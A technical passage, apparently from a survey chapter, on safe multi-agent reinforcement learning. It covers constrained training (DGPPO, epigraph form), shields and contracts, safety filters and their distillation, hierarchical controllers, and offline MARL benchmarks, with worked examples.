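**Switching between gradients.** The simplest rule is to reduce the task cost when no state in the batch violates the safety condition, and to reduce the violation otherwise. With this rule, one violation in a batch of 16,384 samples would discard the task gradient from the other 16,383.

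**Projecting the gradients.** DGPPO therefore tries to remove only the part of the task gradient that could interfere with safety. If the task gradient is (3, 1) and the constraint gradient is (1, 0), projection leaves (0, 1). Zhang and colleagues show that, if every state had its own policy parameters, leaving the violating states out of the task gradient would have the same effect. Each sample then needs only one learning signal:

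$$\tilde A_i = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } \hat C_i = 0, \\ \nu\,\hat C_i & \text{if } \hat C_i > 0, \end{cases}$$

where $A_i$ is the ordinary advantage for task cost. Training makes actions with a high $\tilde A_i$ less likely. The weight $\nu$ starts at 1 and doubles halfway and again three quarters of the way through training. In a real network, states share parameters, so the projection is only approximate and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their theorem applies.

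### How DGPPO performed

Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO in three simulation engines, on four navigation tasks with simulated distance sensors and three tasks in which agents push or turn an object. Most tests used three agents, and one task also had versions with five and seven. They compared DGPPO to MAPPO-Lagrangian and InforMARL, a graph-based method related to MAPPO, trained with several fixed collision penalties and one that grew during training. They trained each method three times and tested each run from 32 starting positions.

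DGPPO used the same settings for every task and achieved the lowest task cost among the methods with safety rates close to 100%. The baselines needed different settings for different tasks, and settings that made them safe often led to poor task performance. On the package task, replacing DGPPO's learned barrier function with the plain distance constraint lowered the safety rate by about 15%.

They also trained DGPPO with eight agents and tested it on larger teams at the same density. The safety rate is the share of agents that stay safe for the whole run, so it can hide collisions in a large team:

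| Agents | Safety rate | Unsafe agents per run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0 |
| 32 | 98.7% | 0.4 |
| 128 | 98.2% | 2.3 |
| 512 | 98.5% | 7.7 |

An operator who cannot accept a single collision would reject the team of 512. Zhang and colleagues also say that DGPPO cannot handle traffic much denser than it was trained on. Runs in the navigation tasks are also short, lasting less than four seconds (128 steps of 0.03 seconds).

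### The epigraph form

The epigraph form also avoids a multiplier, but does so by turning the task cost into a second constraint. It introduces a cost allowance $z$ and looks for the policy that minimises the larger of two numbers:

$$V(x, z) = \min_\pi \max\{\text{worst future constraint value},\ \text{total task cost} - z\}.$$

If $V(x,z) \le 0$, some policy is safe and costs no more than $z$. The smallest such $z$ is the best cost that a safe policy can achieve. Suppose a team has three plans:

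| Plan | Task cost | Worst constraint value | Larger number at $z = 5$ | Larger number at $z = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 4 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Normal route | 6 | −0.1 | 1 | **0** |
| Long detour | 9 | −0.5 | 4 | 3 |

No plan reaches zero at $z = 5$, but the normal route does at $z = 6$, so it is the best safe plan. The shortcut does not reach zero at any $z$, however low its cost.

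*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the epigraph form to teams that act at irregular intervals. In continuous time, a value function satisfies a differential equation, and a network can learn the function by reducing its error in that equation. Networks trained this way fit jumps in the value function poorly, and the epigraph form removes the jump that a collision penalty creates.

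Earlier epigraph methods sampled $z$ at random during training and then searched for the right value at every step of deployment. EPI, the new method, calculates $z$ during training from the outputs of two networks, one that predicts the task cost and one that predicts the worst constraint value. The deployed policies don't need $z$. However, if the predicted constraint value is positive, no $z$ satisfies the condition, and the algorithm instead uses a range that the designer sets for each task.

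Wang and colleagues compared EPI with MACPO, two Lagrangian methods, an earlier epigraph method and a barrier-function method on simulated particles and multi-agent robots. EPI had the lowest task cost and the fewest violations in almost every scenario. MACPO was overly conservative in these tests. On a small problem with a known solution, EPI's value estimates were close to the true values, while the estimates from a version with collision penalties were so far off that the researchers divided them by 20 to fit them on the same graph.

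When Wang and colleagues set $z$ below the calculated value during training, violations rose sharply and task cost fell only slightly. Setting it too high reduced violations but raised task cost. An error in the cost network can therefore lead to more safety violations.

### What a learned barrier function does not guarantee

The barrier theorems apply to an exact function that meets its condition in every relevant state, but training produces a network that approximates such a function on sampled states. If the network's error can be as large as 0.1, it may predict −0.05 when the true value is +0.05, which would mean the policy is heading for a violation.

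Checking more samples reduces the uncertainty only slowly. If engineers check 10,000 independent steps and find no broken condition, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03% per step, at 95% confidence. Five drones together take 1,000 steps in a full mission, so up to 26% of missions could include at least one broken condition. The proof would not cover those missions, although not every broken condition causes a collision.

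The learned function's predictions are based on teammates following the policy from training, so they may be wrong when a person takes over one of the drones. DGPPO also does not account for random disturbances such as gusts of wind. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to satisfy in all states through learning, and their earlier work describes formal verification of the GCBF+ networks as difficult, if not impossible. A run-time filter that uses the same learned function to check actions inherits its errors.

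### Teams that stay safe by doing nothing

When rewards come late, a constrained team can easily learn to do nothing. Suppose the drones earn only the final 100 points, and early in training they complete one mission in 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth about 13.5 at the start of the mission, so the expected benefit of flying is 0.135. If flying also causes 0.5 collisions per mission, hovering is better at any multiplier above 0.27.

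The team then learns to hover, and with a budget of zero it keeps hovering. Without collisions the multiplier stops rising, but it cannot fall either. Hovering also earns no reward from which the team could learn that flying is worthwhile. With a budget of 0.01 collisions and $\eta = 10$, the multiplier would fall by 0.1 per update, but from 24 it would take nearly 240 updates before the reward for flying outweighed the collision penalty again.

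The results for DGPPO do not show whether it avoids this trap, because its navigation tasks penalise agents at every step for their distance from the goal, so an idle team immediately does badly. GCBF+ agents can get stuck even though a nominal controller pushes them towards their goals. In one test, a GCBF+ agent stopped behind a large obstacle because stopping was the safe action closest to flying straight ahead. DGPPO, which minimises cost over the whole run, went around the obstacle.

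A safety rate alone cannot reveal an idle team. GCBF+'s evaluation therefore reports three rates, for agents that stay safe, agents that reach their goals and agents that do both. Three invented teams show why this is necessary:

| Team | Safe | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Timid | 99% | 40% | 40% |
| Capable | 97% | 95% | 93% |

A team that never takes off would rank first on safety alone. Similarly, one baseline for GCBF+, a hand-designed barrier method that braked hard whenever it found no permitted action, was almost 100% safe, but few of its agents reached their goals.

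Engineers can include a policy that never moves as a baseline, and report collisions per kilometre flown as well as per mission. A warning sign during training is that constraint violations and distance travelled fall together while the reward stays flat. Training the same team without the constraint helps find the cause. If that team also fails, the reward is probably too hard to find. If it succeeds, the constraint is probably suppressing exploration, and the designer can first teach the task in a simulator and tighten the limit gradually.

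## Blocking unsafe actions while the team runs

A team trained under constraints can still propose actions that lead to a collision, because it learned the limits from samples. Engineers therefore place a component between the policy and the motors to check each action before the equipment carries it out. One type, called a shield, removes or replaces unsafe actions, and engineers compute it in advance from a formal specification. Another type, called a safety filter, calculates at each step the smallest change that makes the proposed action safe.

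### Building a shield

An action can be harmless now and still make a crash unavoidable. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by 1, and it then moves at the new speed. It crashes if it reaches the wall. At speed 3 and distance 3, the drone can brake to speed 2 and end the step 1 cell from the wall. At the next step it can only slow to speed 1, so it hits the wall.

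Shield synthesis finds such states by working backwards from the crashes:

| Round | States removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed 2 at distance 1; speed 3 at distance 1 or 2 | Every action crashes at once |
| 2 | Speed 3 at distance 3 | Braking leads to speed 2 at distance 1; any other action crashes |
| 3 | None | The calculation stops |

The remaining states form the winning region. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state lies in this region. At speed 2, for example, the drone may accelerate only if it is at least 7 cells away, because the next step takes it 3 cells closer and it then needs a distance of 4 cells to stop safely.

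The calculation is called a safety game because it assumes the environment's worst response whenever several are possible. For rules about the order of events, the game uses pairs of an environment state and a monitor state. Under the low-battery rule, each drone position appears three times, once for each state of the monitor automaton. The algorithm first removes every pair whose monitor state marks a violation.

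Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, build shields from a model that lists the possible transitions but not their probabilities. A gust that occurs once in a million steps therefore restricts a drone as much as one that occurs every minute. If the model omits a possible gust, the safety guarantee no longer holds. The model must also be finite, so engineers must divide continuous positions and speeds into cells.

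The number of combinations a central shield must cover grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the drone task, one drone has 400 possible positions, two have 160,000 joint positions, and five have about 10 trillion. Five drones also have 3,125 joint actions available in each joint position, so a central shield would have to cover about $3 \times 10^{16}$ combinations, even before adding targets or monitors.

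Brorholt and colleagues measured how long it takes to compute shields for a simulated platoon of cars. Each controlled car brakes, coasts or accelerates once a second and must keep the gap to the car in front between 0 and 200 metres. With three cars, two of them controlled, the computation of a central shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, the computation took 78 minutes. Computing separate shields for the individual cars took 3 seconds.

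### One unsafe pair of actions

Separate shields need less computation, but they can forbid safe joint actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. For instance, 1 could mean entering a narrow corridor and 0 could mean waiting. The team earns the most reward from (1,0), where the first agent enters and the second waits.

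Each agent's mask is the set of actions it may choose.

| Shield | Agent 1's mask | Agent 2's mask | Joint actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Depends on agent 2 | Depends on agent 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
| Each mask safe against every teammate action | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Agent 2 promises always to play 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |

If each agent's mask must be safe against anything the teammate might do, both agents wait forever. Agent 2's promise makes the best action available again, and neither agent has to communicate at run time. But it also rules out (0,1), so agent 2 can never use the corridor. If agent 2 needs to pass later, the designer has to write a conditional promise, such as waiting until agent 1 is through.

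### Splitting a shield among agents

One approach is to compute a central shield and then divide it among the agents. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the method of Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) starts from a joint action known to be safe, then adds actions to the agents' masks as long as every combination remains safe and each agent can still tell which state the shield is in.

In the corridor example, starting from (0,0), this procedure can let agent 1 enter, which keeps (1,0), or let agent 2 enter, which keeps (0,1), but not both. Since it checks only safety, it may keep the less rewarding option. It also requires the central shield, which may take too much computation to construct.

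Factored shields, an earlier approach, divide the space instead of the team. Each shield covers one region, and agents join or leave it when they cross the region's border. Brorholt and colleagues point out that this saves little computation unless few agents ever interact.

Brorholt and colleagues' own method never computes a central shield. In the platoon, a car cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, and a collision brings both cars to a standstill, after which the car that was hit may be unable to avoid the car in front. Separate shields can therefore guarantee safety only for the rearmost car. The method solves this with assume-guarantee reasoning, applied in order from the rear of the platoon to the front. The rear car's shield guarantees that it will not hit the car ahead. The shield for that car relies on this guarantee and provides the same one to the next car, and so on.

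The order prevents circular reasoning. If A is shown to be safe only by assuming B is safe, and B only by assuming A is, neither has been shown to be safe. The method works well for a platoon because all the cars have the same task, so a single 6.5-second computation covers ten cars. The designer still has to find suitable promises, a task the researchers call "an art".

The order also lets Brorholt and colleagues train the cars one at a time, starting from the front. Because the shields rule out collisions from behind, what a car observes no longer depends on the cars behind it. Each car therefore learns among teammates whose policies are fixed.

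In the ten-car platoon, the aim was to minimize the sum of the following distances over 100 seconds. This method's total was 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving under the same shields. A single shielded policy that chose all the cars' actions together did only slightly better than random driving.

The best unshielded MAPPO policy had a lower cost, 16,854, because its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. Each step in an unsafe state carried a penalty of 1,600.

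### Promises certified together

The agents' promises cannot be put in order in some teams. For example, two warehouse robots may each have to make way when the other carries a requested shelf. Adalat and colleagues therefore check all the promises at once. They call the set of promises, one temporal-logic formula per agent, a contract.

A contract must first be strong enough that the team's safety rule holds whenever every agent keeps its promise. The algorithm then combines the environment model with one monitor for each promise and removes every state in which a promise has been broken. Next, it removes each state where no choice of masks keeps every permitted joint action within the remaining states, and repeats this step until it reaches a fixed point, where a round removes nothing. The algorithm certifies the contract if the starting state remains.

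This allows promises to depend on one another without circular reasoning, because the final masks satisfy all of them at once. If several combinations of masks would work, the algorithm picks one that permits as many actions as possible.

The agents do not need to communicate while they run if each can compute its own mask from its observations and the name of the current contract. This may be impossible when an agent observes only part of the environment. For example, a drone that cannot detect whether its teammate has left the corridor cannot determine whether it is allowed to enter.

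In Pressure Plate, one of the test tasks, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, either agent might step off its plate at any moment, so the runner must stay out of the doorways and cannot finish. If both promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, it can go through.

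### Choosing a contract during training

Several contracts may be safe but lead to very different returns. Adalat and colleagues build a library of certified contracts before training by searching through short formulas. During training, a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs, selects a contract for each block of 5 or 10 episodes. After trying each contract once, it picks the one with the highest score:

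$$\hat\mu_C + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1 + \sum_{C'} N_{C'})}{N_C}}.$$

$\hat\mu_C$ is the contract's average return and $N_C$ counts the blocks that used it. Older blocks lose 5% of their weight with each new block, because old returns become less informative as the agents learn. The second term favours contracts with little recent data.

Suppose the library has two contracts. Contract A averages 5.0 with a count of 8, and contract B averages 4.2 with a count of 1. With $\beta = 1$, their scores are 5.54 and 5.72, so the team tries B next. B may earn less, but it is also certified, so trying it does not endanger safety as long as the team changes contracts only between episodes.

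The researchers compared 15 algorithm variants on six simulated tasks, with three runs of a million steps for each setting.

| Task | Learning agents | Do separate shields work without promises? | Contracts checked | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 2 | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Train routing | 2 | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Joint foraging | 2 | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Grid routing | 2 | No | 4,097 | 81 |
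| Warehouse | 2 | No | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | No | 2 | 1 |

In cases where separate shields worked without promises, teams using contracts earned higher returns than teams using those shields, and nearly matched a shielded team under central control. Training with contracts took about as long as training with ordinary shields, not counting the time needed to build the library.

These results are better evidence for joint certification than for the bandit. In Pressure Plate only one contract passed, so the bandit had nothing to choose between. In the warehouse none of the certified contracts was stricter than the safety rule, so checking the masks together was enough. The tasks had at most three learning agents, and the product of environment and monitor states still grows quickly with team size.

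Adalat and colleagues prove that the library can recover the best safe return if one of its contracts permits an optimal safe policy, but not that the bandit will find this contract.

### Filters that change an action as little as possible

A shield's list of permitted actions suits a drone that moves one cell at a time. For continuous speeds or accelerations, engineers more often use a safety filter. In Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, the filter takes the team's proposed action $u_{\text{raw}}$ and solves

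$$\min_u\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - u_{\text{raw}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_c^\top u \ge b_c \ \text{ for every constraint } c.$$

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The constraints come from control barrier functions, one for each pair of agents and one for each pairing of an agent with an obstacle or wall. Here the barrier value $h$ is positive in safe states, the opposite of the sign convention for DGPPO.

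Suppose two drones fly straight at each other and $h$ is the gap between them beyond a safety margin. The barrier condition limits their closing speed to $\alpha h$. With $\alpha = 3$ per second and $h = 0.4$ metres, they can close at up to 1.2 metres per second. If the proposed speed for each is 1 metre per second, their closing speed would be 2 metres per second, so the filter slows both to 0.6.

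A central filter needs the state and proposed action of every agent. The number of agent pairs grows from 3 with three agents to 190 with twenty. Gadipudi and colleagues measured 0.3 milliseconds per solution for three agents and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty. The time for twenty agents is a third of what is available in each control step, excluding any delay in collecting the data.

### Short-sighted corrections and deadlock

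If the two drones keep proposing to fly straight ahead, the filter keeps slowing them down. With a control step of 0.05 seconds, the gap beyond the margin shrinks by 15% per step. After one second it is 1.6 centimetres, and the drones are closing at less than 5 centimetres per second. The smallest correction is always to slow down rather than turn, so they end up almost motionless, face to face. In this deadlock, the drones do not collide, but they never reach their goals.

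The filter checks only the current step, so it does not detect when a larger change now would let both drones pass. A common remedy is to add a sideways component to the proposed action before filtering it. In the controller that Gadipudi and colleagues use for training, both drones turn the same way around each other, so they move apart. This may not help in a narrow corridor, where one drone has to back out and let the other through.

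If the policy sets acceleration instead of speed, a drone may already be moving too fast for any available acceleration to satisfy the barrier condition. The filter used by Gadipudi and colleagues is then allowed to violate the constraint, at a high penalty, so that it can always return an action. Training produced no collisions whether agents set their speed or their acceleration, but the researchers claim a guarantee only for agents that set their speed directly.

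### Policies that lean on the filter

A policy trained with a filter may never learn to be safe without it. Suppose the filter limits a drone to 1.2 metres per second as it approaches a wall. Proposals of 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0 all result in the same speed and the same reward, so the reward doesn't teach the policy to propose lower speeds. The filter also keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the policy never learns how to recover from one.

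Gadipudi and colleagues trained three simulated agents with a filter and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that searches for the actions its critic rates highest. When the researchers removed the filter, the agents collided in 98.3% of episodes. Neufeld's Pac-Man agent, by contrast, trained without a supervisor and won fewer games once one was added.

Designers can penalise agents for proposing actions that the filter would have to correct, as the CBF-RL method does. But with three agents and four obstacles, teams trained this way reached at most 13% of their goals, even with the filter on. Every route through the crowded centre came close to something, and the penalty discouraged the agents from approaching anything.

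### Distilling the filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues make two changes to train a policy that can fly without a filter. The agents learn only from the actions they carried out, after any correction by the filter. They learn with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never needs to estimate the value of an action missing from the data.

The second change trains the policy on dangerous situations without putting the team in them. The algorithm generates states in which agents are close to a teammate, an obstacle or a wall and moving towards it. In each state, it applies the filter to a goal-seeking controller's action and trains the policy to imitate the result. The deployed policy uses only local observations and takes 0.6 milliseconds per agent per step, regardless of team size.

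The table gives results without the filter for agents that have momentum and were trained in teams of three among four obstacles. The last column gives results for teams of 16, without retraining.

| Training | Collisions, 3 agents | Goals reached, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| IQL alone | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
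| IQL and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

Collision figures are percentages of episodes, and goal figures are percentages of agents that reached their goals. Most of the difference in safety came from distillation. Agents sometimes waited at narrow gaps and failed to reach their goals, but only about 95% of goals in these scenes were reachable even with the filter on.

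Giving distillation less weight raised the goal-reaching rate to 97.9% with three agents, but the collision rate with 16 agents rose to 36%. Doubling distillation's weight instead reduced the 16-agent collision rate to 1.3%, with almost no drop in goal-reaching.

Without the filter, safety depends on how closely the policy imitates it. For agents that set their speed directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that if the policy never exceeds the permitted closing speed by more than $\bar\nu$, the agents enter the safety margin by at most $\bar\nu / \alpha$. With $\alpha = 3$ and an excess of at most 0.3 metres per second, they enter a 0.2-metre margin by at most 0.1 metres. But training makes the excess small only on average over sampled states, while the guarantee requires it to stay within $\bar\nu$ at every step.

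The researchers also bound the probability of a collision, assuming the training samples cover the states the team will meet. For agents with momentum, errors caused by the length of the control step can use up almost the whole margin, so the evidence that these agents are safe comes from tests.

The policies with local observations had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across all training settings. Only 300 of these episodes used the setting in the table, so the collision rate there could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

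Gadipudi and colleagues also flew teams of three and five small Crazyflie drones indoors, with a motion-capture system supplying positions and a ground computer running the policies. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other, which is the kind of command a filter is meant to prevent.

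Removing the filter also makes the rules harder to change. An operator who wants a wider margin or a new no-fly zone can add a constraint to a filter, but would have to retrain a distilled policy. Where the hardware can run a filter quickly enough, it seems better to keep the filter and use distillation to reduce how often it must intervene.

### Learned goals and safe controllers

Hierarchical designs let a learned policy choose where to go and leave the motion to a controller with built-in constraints. In *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025), each agent's upper policy chooses a skill, a short behaviour with a time limit and conditions for when it ends. A quadratic program with barrier constraints then chooses the actions that carry out the skill. Training adjusts the program's parameters, including how cautiously the agent approaches other vehicles, but the barrier constraints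 always apply.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the design in simulated traffic, including merging roads, and reported success and safety rates of at least 95%. Their theorem guarantees safety only if each constraint holds when another vehicle first comes into view, the model of the vehicles' motion is correct, and the program has a solution. The simulator starts vehicles at random places and leaves crashed ones on the road for two seconds, so the first condition may not always hold.

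*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids solving an optimisation problem at every step. The upper policy, a version of MAPPO, sets a nearby target position for each agent at fixed intervals. The lower controller treats the remaining safety margin as an additional variable and uses a direct matrix calculation to remove the part of the motion that would break the constraint. It also limits how fast the margin can shrink, and this limit tightens as the margin approaches zero.

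The required separation includes braking distance. For two agents closing at speed $v$, each able to brake at $a$, the controller adds $v^2/(4a)$. At 2 metres per second, with $a = 2$ metres per second squared, this is 0.5 metres. For a fixed obstacle it is 1 metre, because only the agent can brake. The shorter distance between agents is therefore safe only if the teammate also brakes, which a human pilot or a drone with a failed motor may not do.

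Guo and colleagues trained with three agents and three obstacles, and they report almost perfect safety rates with up to 21 agents or obstacles. They also note that HMARL-CBF performed worse than DGPPO in its own developers' results on the same simulated tasks.

A hierarchy can make a sparse reward easier to find. If the upper policy sets a target every 10 steps, each drone makes 20 decisions in a 200-step mission instead of 200, and a team of five makes 100 instead of 1,000. Random exploration also covers more ground. After 200 random one-cell moves, a drone is typically about 14 cells from its start. On a grid with no edges, it would be about 45 cells away after 20 moves to random targets 10 cells apart. A rover that stays at a rock for a whole interval also gives its teammates more time to arrive.

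A hierarchy does not remove the delay. Guo and colleagues discount rewards by the number of steps that have passed, so a late reward loses as much value as it would without a hierarchy. The HMARL-CBF traffic results do not show how much a hierarchy helps with sparse rewards, because the agents received frequent rewards for driving well.

A safe lower controller also gives agents less reason to hover, because exploring no longer causes collisions. But the controller may block the only route to the reward, as separate shields do in Pressure Plate. The team then has neither a reward nor a recorded violation to learn from. Engineers can detect this by logging how often the controller overrides the proposed motion and how far each agent ends up from its target.

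## Training and judging policies from logged data

A filter or a safe lower controller makes live training less dangerous, but the agents still have to try out actions on the equipment, which few grid or rail operators would allow. These operators usually have years of records of how dispatchers or an older controller ran the system, and offline reinforcement learning can train a policy from those records without new interaction. Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ordinary training repeatedly deploys untested policies to collect data, which is dangerous for a team of autonomous vehicles.

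### Actions that the log does not contain

Q-learning moves each estimate towards the estimated value of the best next action. If the log doesn't contain that action, its value is only the network's extrapolation. Say a drone is nearing a landing pad, and the log contains slow approaches, worth 10, and approaches with a pause, worth 9, but no fast approaches. The network estimates 14 for a fast approach, but the true value is −50 because the drone would hit the pad. In a simulator, the drone would try the fast approach and crash, and training would correct the estimate. Offline, the estimate stays at 14, so the policy chooses the fast approach, and further updates pass the error back to earlier steps.

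Choosing the highest estimate can overstate an action's value even when the individual estimates are unbiased. If ten actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 too high. Over 200 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, repeated updates can increase this error to about 130 points.

Shao and colleagues demonstrated the effect with five agents, three states and 1,000 logged samples, all with rewards above 80% of the maximum. QMIX's value estimates grew exponentially, far above the highest possible return, and the resulting policy was poor despite the good data.

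*B3C* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) limits the damage by clipping the critic's target at the highest return in the log. This stops the runaway growth but does not identify the bad action. If the highest logged return is 12, the fast approach still looks better than the slow one.

### Joint actions are rarer still

Suppose each of five drones has a preferred action that appears in 20% of the data, independently of what the others do. The joint action then appears in $0.2^5 = 0.032\%$ of the data. In 100,000 logged steps, each drone's preferred action occurs about 20,000 times, but the joint action occurs only about 32 times. Even if none of those 32 led to a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. With seven drones, the joint action would occur about once.

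Logged data can leave larger gaps in coverage of joint actions when the agents' actions are correlated than when they are independent. Suppose two drones in the log always passed each other by both swerving left or both swerving right, each half the time. The log covers left and right well for each drone, but it contains no case of one going left while the other goes right. A coverage check on each agent's own actions would miss this gap.

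### Penalising unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a single-agent method, adds a penalty to the training loss that lowers the values of actions the current policy would choose and raises the values of logged actions. For a policy $\pi$ and a logging policy $\beta$, the strength of the penalty depends on the average of $\pi/\beta - 1$ over the policy's choices. This average becomes very large when the team is treated as one agent. If each of five agents always picks an action that the logging policy picks 20% of the time, the average for the team is $1/0.2^5 - 1 = 3{,}124$. The team would then almost never depart from the logged behavior.

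CFCQL, the method of Shao and colleagues, changes one agent's action at a time and leaves the teammates' logged actions in place. Its critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big[\sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i,\ \mathbf{a}_{-i} \sim \beta}\, Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a} \sim \beta}\, Q(s,\mathbf{a})\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - y)^2\big],$$

where $y$ is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted next value, and the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. In the same example, the value is $1/0.2 - 1 = 4$, whatever the size of the team. Shao and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimate still does not exceed the policy's true value. Their formulas treat the logged agents as choosing independently, though, and a well-coordinated team does not.

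*Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (2026) extends the idea by training a small network to control the replacement of logged actions. It uses ten value networks to measure how uncertain the resulting estimates are.

A conservative critic can still produce a poor policy. In *Plan Better Amid Conservatism*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2021) used CQL to train agents to spread out over a set of landmarks. The improvement over the logged behaviour shrank as the team grew from one agent to five, but not in a version of the task that needed no cooperation. They traced the problem to the policy update, which follows the gradient of the value function and can get stuck at a local maximum, and one stuck agent is enough to spoil the team's coordination.

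Their remedy, OMAR, adds a search. Each agent samples candidate actions, shifts the sampling towards those with high values, and after a few rounds keeps the best candidate $\hat a_i$. The policy then maximises

$$(1-\tau)\,Q_i(o_i, \pi_i(o_i)) - \tau\,(\pi_i(o_i) - \hat a_i)^2.$$

If candidates at −0.5, 0 and 0.6 have values of 3, 1 and 5, exponential weighting centres the next round of samples on 0.46. This pulls an agent stuck at −0.5 towards the higher peak. But the search uses the critic's estimated values, so where the critic overestimates, the search will find the false peak more reliably than a gradient would.

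### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit constraint Q-learning (ICQ) never asks for the value of a missing action. Its target averages over logged next actions and gives more weight to better ones:

$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}' \sim \beta}\Big[\tfrac{1}{Z}\, e^{Q(s',\mathbf{a}')/\alpha}\, Q(s',\mathbf{a}')\Big],$$

where $Z$ is the average of the exponential weights. If two equally common next actions have values of 4 and 6 and $\alpha = 1$, the average is 5.76. The fast landing has no weight at all, whatever the network would guess for it. Each agent then learns by weighted imitation, copying logged actions in proportion to the same exponential weights. For teams, ICQ writes the joint value as a weighted sum of the agents' values. *Oryx* (2025) builds a sequence model for large teams on ICQ's rule.

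OMIGA, from *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Global-to-Local Value Regularization* (2023), starts with a penalty on how far the whole team departs from the log and derives a separate rule for each agent. The joint values are $Q_{tot} = \sum_i w_i Q_i + b$ and $V_{tot} = \sum_i w_i V_i + b$, where the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b$ depend on the state. Training repeats three steps, all on logged actions:

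1. Fit each $V_i$ by minimising the average of $e^{w_i (Q_i - V_i)/\alpha} + w_i V_i/\alpha$.
2. Fit $Q_{tot}$ to $r + \gamma V_{tot}(s')$.
3. Train each policy to imitate logged actions with weight $e^{w_i (Q_i - V_i)/\alpha}$.

The first loss is asymmetric in the same way as the one IMAP uses for its $v$ networks. The third step shows the effect of the team weights. With $\alpha = 1$, a logged action that is 2 points better than usual gets a weight of 2.7 for an agent with $w_i = 0.5$, but only 1.2 for an agent with $w_i = 0.1$. Agents with more influence on the team value therefore move further from the logged behavior.

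Even if each agent copies only logged actions, the team can take joint actions that never appear in the log. In the swerving example, each drone learns to go left half the time and right half the time. Because the drones choose independently, one picks left and the other right in half of all encounters, which never happens in the log. They avoid this only if both can observe something that determines which way to go.

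### Whether the ranking survives fair baselines

Each of these methods came with results showing that it outperformed its predecessors. Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024), in *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL through Standardised Baselines*, reran the comparison with simple methods on the original datasets. Their StarCraft baseline used independent Q-learners with the CQL penalty and no team value. For continuous control, one baseline used independent agents trained to choose actions the critic values highly while staying close to logged actions, and the other used a central critic with the CQL penalty. The better baseline matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets.

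| Dataset | Published results | Better simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 5m_vs_6m, good data (return) | OMIGA 8.3 | 12.4 |
| Hopper robot, expert data (return) | OMIGA 860 | 3,553 |
| Ant robot, expert data (return) | OMIGA 2,055 | 2,053 |
| Cooperative navigation, random data (expert = 100) | CFCQL 62, OMAR 34 | 130 |
| StarCraft 2s3z, mixed data (games won) | ICQ 85%, CFCQL 84% | 97% |
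| StarCraft 2s3z, medium data (games won) | CFCQL 40% | 16% |

The claims were weak even on the original numbers. OMIGA was significantly better than every competitor on only 3 of its 24 datasets, OMAR on 2 of 12 and CFCQL on 10 of 32. All the papers compared their methods with "multi-agent CQL", but used that name for quite different algorithms.

Taking the better of two baselines on each dataset favours the baselines somewhat, and the choice between them matters a lot in practice. On the Hopper expert data, the independent agents scored 3,553 and the central critic scored 82. On another Hopper dataset, the central critic scored 1,738 and the independent agents 231. An operator who cannot run test flights has no easy way of knowing which baseline to pick.

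Training for longer can also reverse the ranking of two methods. On one StarCraft map, QMIX with the CQL penalty was ahead of behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions, after 25,000 updates but behind it after 50,000. Choosing the right point to stop requires live tests, which offline training is supposed to avoid.

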